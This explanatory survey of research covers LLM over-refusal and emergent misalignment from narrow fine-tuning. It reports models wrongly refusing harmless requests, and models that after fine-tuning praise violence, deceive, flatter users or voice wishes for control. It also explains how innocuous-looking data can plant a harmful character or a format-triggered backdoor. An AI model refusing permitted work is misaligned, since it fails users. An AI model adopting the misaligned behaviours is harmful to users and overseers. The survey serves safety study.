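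Kim and Kim conclude that the refusal sentence drives over-refusal. Their results suggest that its sameness matters more than its meaning, because "Thank you for asking!" had almost the same effect, and varying the refusal sentence weakened it. A model can learn to produce a fixed opening whenever it spots a risky word, but to write a reason it has to deal with the content of the request. Kim and Kim also examined which words most influenced each model on 79 XSTest questions. In the model trained on both the refusal sentence and the reasons, these were isolated risky words in 48 cases and meaningful parts of the question in seven. In the model trained on reasons alone, they were meaningful parts of the question in 78 cases.

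Another experiment linked refusal to particular words, though not very precisely. Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to responses about one of five keywords, roughly 51 of the 256 responses, then asked 50 harmless questions containing each keyword. When the chosen word was "shoot", the share of "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72%. For "kill" it fell only from 82% to 76%, a difference of three questions. For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but most of that drop also occurred when the sentence was attached to any of the other keywords.

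The two studies suggest complementary changes: adding harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and replacing the stock apology with specific reasons. Neither study tested the two changes together.

### Refusing too much and too little

A model trained to answer everything would get a perfect score on a test that measured only over-refusal, just as a model trained to answer nothing would if the test measured only harmful answers. OR-Bench therefore includes toxic prompts as well as harmless ones, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both errors together.

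A higher α or a stricter instruction makes a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, just as a lower alarm threshold produces more true and false alarms. Better training examples can reduce both wrongful refusals and harmful answers by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tries to do this during reinforcement learning by rewarding a model for answering harmless prompts helpfully and for not refusing them.

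XSTest (2023), an early test of over-refusal, found substantial levels of it in several leading models of the time and attributed it to "lexical overfitting", meaning too much sensitivity to certain words. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio input, and found over-refusal rates of 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average rate. The study of competing rewards grades refusal by degree, from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a response that lectures the user or ends the conversation. A search for stock refusal phrases misses responses that politely avoid the question.

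#### Rates for 2026 models

The leading laboratories report much lower rates on their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers harmless requests on sensitive subjects and harmful requests in the same 16 policy areas. Anthropic tested the models through its programming interface (API) without extra instructions, and on its website, claude.ai, where a system prompt gives the model standing safety instructions.

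| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 94.67% | 0.34% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 96.34% | 0.47% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 96.67% | 1.54% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 96.94% | 0.59% | 99.54% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | 97.09% | not offered | not offered |

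The system prompt made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Without it, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests but handled harmful ones worst, partly because the grading was strict. The model often refused a harmful request and then added related detail meant to reduce harm. The trade-off between safety and refusing harmless requests does not explain every difference between models, since Fable 5.1 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures on claude.ai. In Anthropic's coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refused more harmless ones.

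OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental caveats. The two companies use different prompts, so their results are not comparable.

Anthropic's figures also leave out the separate classifiers that check requests to its released models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains that Fable 5's classifiers were strict because the model without them is as good at hacking as one that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. When the classifiers block a request, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable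 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic showing no such fallback in more than 95% of sessions. These results are compatible if few sessions involve those subjects. A biologist could still find the model nearly useless despite its low average refusal rate.

In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). According to the September system card, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but will still block some benign uses. Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos 5.2,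 the same model with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Refusal in other languages

Refusal often weakens in other languages for both kinds of request, as expected if it depends partly on English phrases. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on the same neutral prompts about groups of people, in English and in Swahili. The model refused 169 in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refused prompts concerned race or ethnicity, a pattern similar to how toxicity filters treated identity words. Google's Gemini refused none in either language, so the problem is avoidable.

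Chatbots can be much less likely to refuse harmful requests in languages with little training text. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models refused on average 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plentiful training text, 78.9% in those with a moderate amount and 43.9% in those with little. In most of the 23 languages, the models' internal states still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85, so poor comprehension is probably not the whole explanation. The models had apparently learned to recognise harmful requests in some languages without learning to refuse them reliably.

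*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human ratings, found that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with the difference depending on the type of harm.

Over-refusal can also have different causes in different languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined models asked to rewrite hateful text without the hate. It linked wrongful refusals in Spanish largely to swear words, which were much rarer in the refused French, German, Korean and Chinese requests. The study suggests that safety training centred on English fits those four languages poorly.

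Training a model in one language can change its refusals in another. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. Its refusal rate fell by 9.3 percentage points in Swahili, which the examples did not include, and by an average of 4.9 points in six other languages. With a different set of harmless examples, the study detected no fall in Swahili. A developer who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose may therefore weaken its refusals in languages they did not test. This effect is milder than the changes in character that some narrow datasets cause.

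Safety training in many languages is the obvious way to teach a model to refuse harmful requests in those languages, and it need not make the model refuse more harmless requests in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested three models on harmless requests that differed only slightly from harmful ones. After multilingual safety training, the share of these requests refused in English fell from 20.8% to 6.2% for Apertus and changed little for Olmo (10.3% to 10.1%) and Llama (6.4% to 5.8%).

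Developers also need to publish results for each language. Anthropic's rates combine Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. If the prompts were split evenly among them, Sonnet 5's rate of 1.54% on claude.ai could mean similar rates in all seven languages, or almost 11% in one and zero in the other six.

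## Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples

Fine-tuning a chatbot for an ordinary purpose can weaken its refusals, but some small datasets change much more of its behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw it didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended violence, praised Nazis or called for the eradication of humanity. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour across many subjects after fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow subject. *Nature* published their work in January 2026.

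### Insecure code and its controls

The researchers had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so garbled text did not count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

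The effect also appears in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice, then asked the models the same eight questions. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Harmful medical advice | Harmful legal advice | Harmful security advice |
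|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

After fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects, no model gave more than 0.5% misaligned answers.

The original experiment had two controls. In one, the assistant answered the same programming requests with secure code. The model did not become misaligned, so training on code alone was not enough to cause the effect. In the other, the assistant gave the original flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model also behaved normally in the standard tests.

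The security-class control matters more because that model learned to write exactly the same code, so flawed code alone cannot explain why only the other model went wrong. The difference was in what the code implied about its author. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, while someone who gives a teacher the flawed example they asked for is being helpful.

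Later tests gave less clear results for this control. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the security-class data (*Conditional misalignment*, April 2026). The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers worded the questions like the classroom requests in the training data. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and GPT-4o trained on the security-class data reached only 0.3%. Nadaf could not reproduce the contrast between flawed code and the security-class version in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Training on flawed code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the security-class version.

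Flawed code is one of many possible causes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't simply be the loss of what safety training taught. It also appeared in a reasoning model that received rewards for wrong answers instead of examples of them.

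### Bird names and economics

Harmless examples can also change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples for *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). In each one, a user asked for a species of bird and the assistant gave a 19th-century name that is no longer used. After three passes through the data, the model often behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. When asked how many states the US had, it answered 38, and it described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A model trained from scratch on old books answers like this because its training data contains nothing later, but GPT-4.1 did so despite having been trained on plenty of modern text.

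Training on other harmless facts had similar effects. A model trained to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The researchers also showed that someone could give a model a harmful character by training it on examples that each look harmless. They repeated some of the experiments on open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1, but they offer no general method for predicting how a dataset will generalise.

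*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, July 2026) tested data closer to what a company might use. The researchers wrote 200 economics questions and had the language model Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers, then asked each copy about subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. A judge model scored the political lean of each response from 0 to 1.

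Outside economics, the right-leaning data moved answers 0.19 to the right on average, and the left-leaning data moved them 0.17 to the left. Answers also shifted on everyday matters such as holidays and food, but barely changed on questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Models trained on right-leaning data even chose the option associated with the right more often when given left and right, clockwise and anticlockwise, or port and starboard. They had no such preference between east and west, which suggests an association between words more than a political belief.

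With five of the training examples in its prompt, the original GPT-4.1 showed most of the fine-tuned model's shift on economics questions, but much less of it on other subjects. Fine-tuning therefore did more than reveal associations that a few examples in the prompt could bring out.

Some of the evidence for extreme views is weaker. The left-leaning model argued that redistributing power usually requires violence or the threat of it, but the question had asked for the strongest case for violent revolution. The right-leaning model also became more extreme on questions designed to draw out far-left views (its score rose from 0.11 to 0.31), so part of the change may be a greater willingness to go along with leading questions. In Gemma 3, an open model, the average shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

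### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Betley and colleagues explain the bird-name result by treating training as a choice between hypotheses about who is speaking:

P(speaker | examples) ∝ P(examples | speaker) × P(speaker)

Suppose a modern assistant would give an obsolete bird name once in 1,000 answers, and a 19th-century speaker would do so half the time. Each example then favours the 19th-century speaker by 500 to 1, and after 208 examples the ordinary modern assistant is no longer a plausible author. But a modern assistant who uses old names only for birds would fit the examples as well as a speaker who is old-fashioned about everything, so the choice between them depends on P(speaker), how plausible each one was beforehand. GPT-4.1's training data included a great deal of text by 19th-century writers and probably none by people who are old-fashioned only about birds, which would make the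 19th-century speaker more plausible.

The researchers offer this explanation after the fact, and neural networks follow Bayes' theorem only loosely. Still, it implies that a broad change should be easier to learn than a narrow one, which can be tested. They cite Turner and colleagues, who trained broadly and narrowly misaligned models on harmful medical advice. The narrowly misaligned model needed larger changes to its parameters to fit the examples equally well.

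Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules. They were looking for a narrow solution, a run that fitted the advice as well as another run but behaved better on other subjects. They found no meaningful difference. This is consistent with the broad solution being the default, but it is a weak test of how hard a narrow solution would be to reach, because changing the learning rate doesn't push a model towards one.

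#### A character the model already knows

A second explanation describes what changes inside the model. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, then artificially strengthened those whose activity had risen most. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the toxic persona, is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

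On this account, the model learned to imitate many characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because that makes the training answers more probable, and the model then answers as that character on every subject. Fine-tuning also weakens some of the model's features, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating certain of these can make a misaligned model behave well again.

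Vetter and colleagues found comparable features in all four of their open models. Strengthening one feature of Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher share than any of their fine-tuning produced. Only a fifth of the features they selected caused any misalignment, but randomly chosen features caused almost none.

Nadaf provides the best evidence that the structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf had an unmodified model read the same text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in its internal state. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the share at 27.5%. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised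 it to as much as 45.4%.

However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. The model may have lost the ability to portray any bad character, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence about why a narrow lesson generalises. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so other parts of the model must help sustain it. Nadaf tested only one model, which had already been trained as an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining created the directions.

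#### Overlapping features

A third explanation is that concepts overlap inside the model, which is also how Li, Chen and colleagues explained their results on toxicity. If the model's internal directions for flawed code and for cruelty overlap, training that moves it towards flawed code also moves it some way towards cruelty, even if it adopts no character. Vetter and colleagues cite a study by Minegishi and colleagues, who found that training data was more likely to cause misalignment if its features lay close to toxic ones.

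Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for a similar link in the changes that training makes. They calculated how each example of secure or insecure code would change the model's parameters and compared this with the change that the model's own harmful answers would cause. The insecure examples were more similar to the harmful answers than the secure ones were, with an AUC of 0.604 in a Qwen model and 0.865 in a Mistral model. Both models were already misaligned, so the link could be a result of the fine-tuning. In Nadaf's unmodified model, the first training step on harmless conversation pushed slightly more directly towards misaligned answers than the first step on insecure code, so a push in that direction is not enough to predict misalignment.

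#### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the idea of a general evil character. They measured how far each of 822 user requests lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal state. After fine-tuning, the models misbehaved less on more distant requests. The correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was calculated from averages of groups of up to 20 requests, so predictions for a single request would be less accurate.

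The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They also found that removing a direction linked to misalignment in one model might not reduce misalignment in another. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised that model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

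Vetter and colleagues also found that the form of the training data mattered. They collected human-written web pages, many about villains and domination, that strongly activated the harmful features. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did.

For comparison, Li and colleagues told unmodified models to act evil and found that distance from the training data had no consistent effect. They take this as proof that fine-tuning does something other than install an evil character. But the results differed greatly between models, and in one of the four, Olmo, the correlation was about the same as after fine-tuning. An evil character that appears more readily in familiar settings would also produce the pattern they found. The three explanations are compatible, since one concerns why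 training favours a broad change, another what changes, and the third how the change reaches unrelated subjects. The change is also uneven, since it varies with distance from the training data.

### Different data, different misbehaviour

If every dataset strengthened the same character, models trained on different data should misbehave in similar ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this with 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out any question on the same subject as the training data. Each result is a share of the possible increase:

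shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards, the shift would be 50%. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content | Change in ability | Change in coherent answers |
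|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 14 billion parameters | 56.5% | 64.1% | 43.8% | 64.3% | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 30.6% | 44.6% | 12.7% | 27.5% | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 23.6% | 40.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 22.0% | 58.7% | 11.6% | 8.3% | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 21.7% | 58.3% | 0.5% | 10.5% | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 19.7% | 33.4% | 17.3% | 8.8% | +0.6 | −12.9 |
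| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 7.9% | 42.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Models with the same score on the original eight questions often misbehaved differently. Among pairs with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 20 percentage points on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average score of zero across the eight models on the original questions, but discrimination rose by 18% of the possible increase. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics also produced a score of zero, while deception rose by 31%.

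Wang and colleagues had found similar variety in GPT-4o. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a wish for control or violated privacy, and models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Training on absurdly wrong advice also led to more satirical answers and more activity in features for sarcasm. If fine-tuning does strengthen characters, different datasets strengthen different mixtures of them.

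### Is the effect real?

Misalignment usually varies from question to question. One of Nadaf's models gave no misaligned answers to some questions, but nearly half of its answers to others were misaligned, so a short list of questions can easily overstate or understate the effect. Some models hardly change at all. But Domingues and colleagues point out that their fine-tuning left an important part of Qwen3.8 unchanged in 48 of its 64 layers, so the model's near-zero result may reflect the training method rather than resistance to bad data.

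The rates also depend on the judge and the threshold. Gupta and colleagues, cited by Domingues and colleagues, found that the same answers could produce substantially different rates if either changed. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores, so a small change in the threshold could reclassify a large group of answers. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, the correlation between their scores and their judge's was only 0.60.

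An unreliable judge makes the exact rates doubtful, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Vetter and colleagues used the same judge for all their models and found under 0.5% misaligned answers from those trained on good advice and at least 16% from those trained on bad advice. In the ideology study, judges from three other model families reproduced the shifts in each subject almost exactly.

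Another possibility is that fine-tuning damages a model, and the judge scores its errors as malice. This may explain part of Ministral's result, because that model lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Damage can't explain Llama 3.3's result, since it lost 1.7 points and had the second-largest shift. The smaller Gemma 3 lost almost as much ability as Ministral but misbehaved far less. The drop in coherent answers is a more difficult problem, because the benchmark scores only coherent answers and so leaves out many more of the smaller Qwen3's answers after fine-tuning than before.

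The most practical objection is that the early experiments used only bad examples, usually written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues instead used human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers also caused it, to a lesser degree. Some of the effect may therefore come from further training of any kind, so a misalignment rate is hard to interpret without a control trained on good examples of the same sort.

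### Adding good data

Real datasets usually contain mostly good examples. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad ones from the same subject. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% was bad, even though the model's answers to test questions had not changed.

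Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave under 0.4% misaligned answers to the standard questions about wishes, boredom and money. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer as a Python string, a format like that of the insecure code. The rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture it was still 22.3%, and GPT-4.1 reached 31.2%.

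In another experiment, the good and bad training examples were more alike, since all were recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

The argument about hypotheses may explain this. Thousands of helpful conversations rule out a speaker who is malicious everywhere, but not one who is malicious whenever a request looks like code. That speaker's malice is still much broader than that of one who only writes flawed programs, because it extends to any subject when the request is formatted like code.

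#### Retraining afterwards

A developer who later discovers that a model is misaligned can retrain it on good examples. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing them to 0.5%.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports an equally quick recovery in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. About 40 safe examples restored good behaviour, which lasted even when the researchers trained the model on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. Without this check, a developer could easily conclude that the safe examples had fixed the model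 permanently.

Retraining can also leave some misbehaviour behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Afterwards, about 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, and 0.41% were with the Python instruction, compared with none before any fine-tuning. This is far less misalignment than remained after mixing, though the amounts of good data differed.

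A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour expected. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious assistant. This is meant to make training less likely to turn the model malicious when nobody asks it to be, and the model did well in the standard tests. But harmless instructions, such as one to be as truth-seeking as possible, brought the misalignment back. They had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In a similar experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the misalignment triggered by the training instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 wrote its own training answers.

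Good data and inoculation therefore still help, but acceptable answers to standard questions are weak evidence that a model is safe. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on both code and conversation should also ask it general questions in the format of the code data. Choosing the right format is harder if the developer doesn't know which examples are bad, and a developer who did know could remove them.

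Reddy and colleagues developed a method that may help find harmful training examples. From a collection of 939,343 examples, they removed the fifth whose effect on a model was most similar to that of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack that searches for ways around refusals. The researchers have not yet tested whether this filtering also removes misbehaviour that appears only in a particular format.
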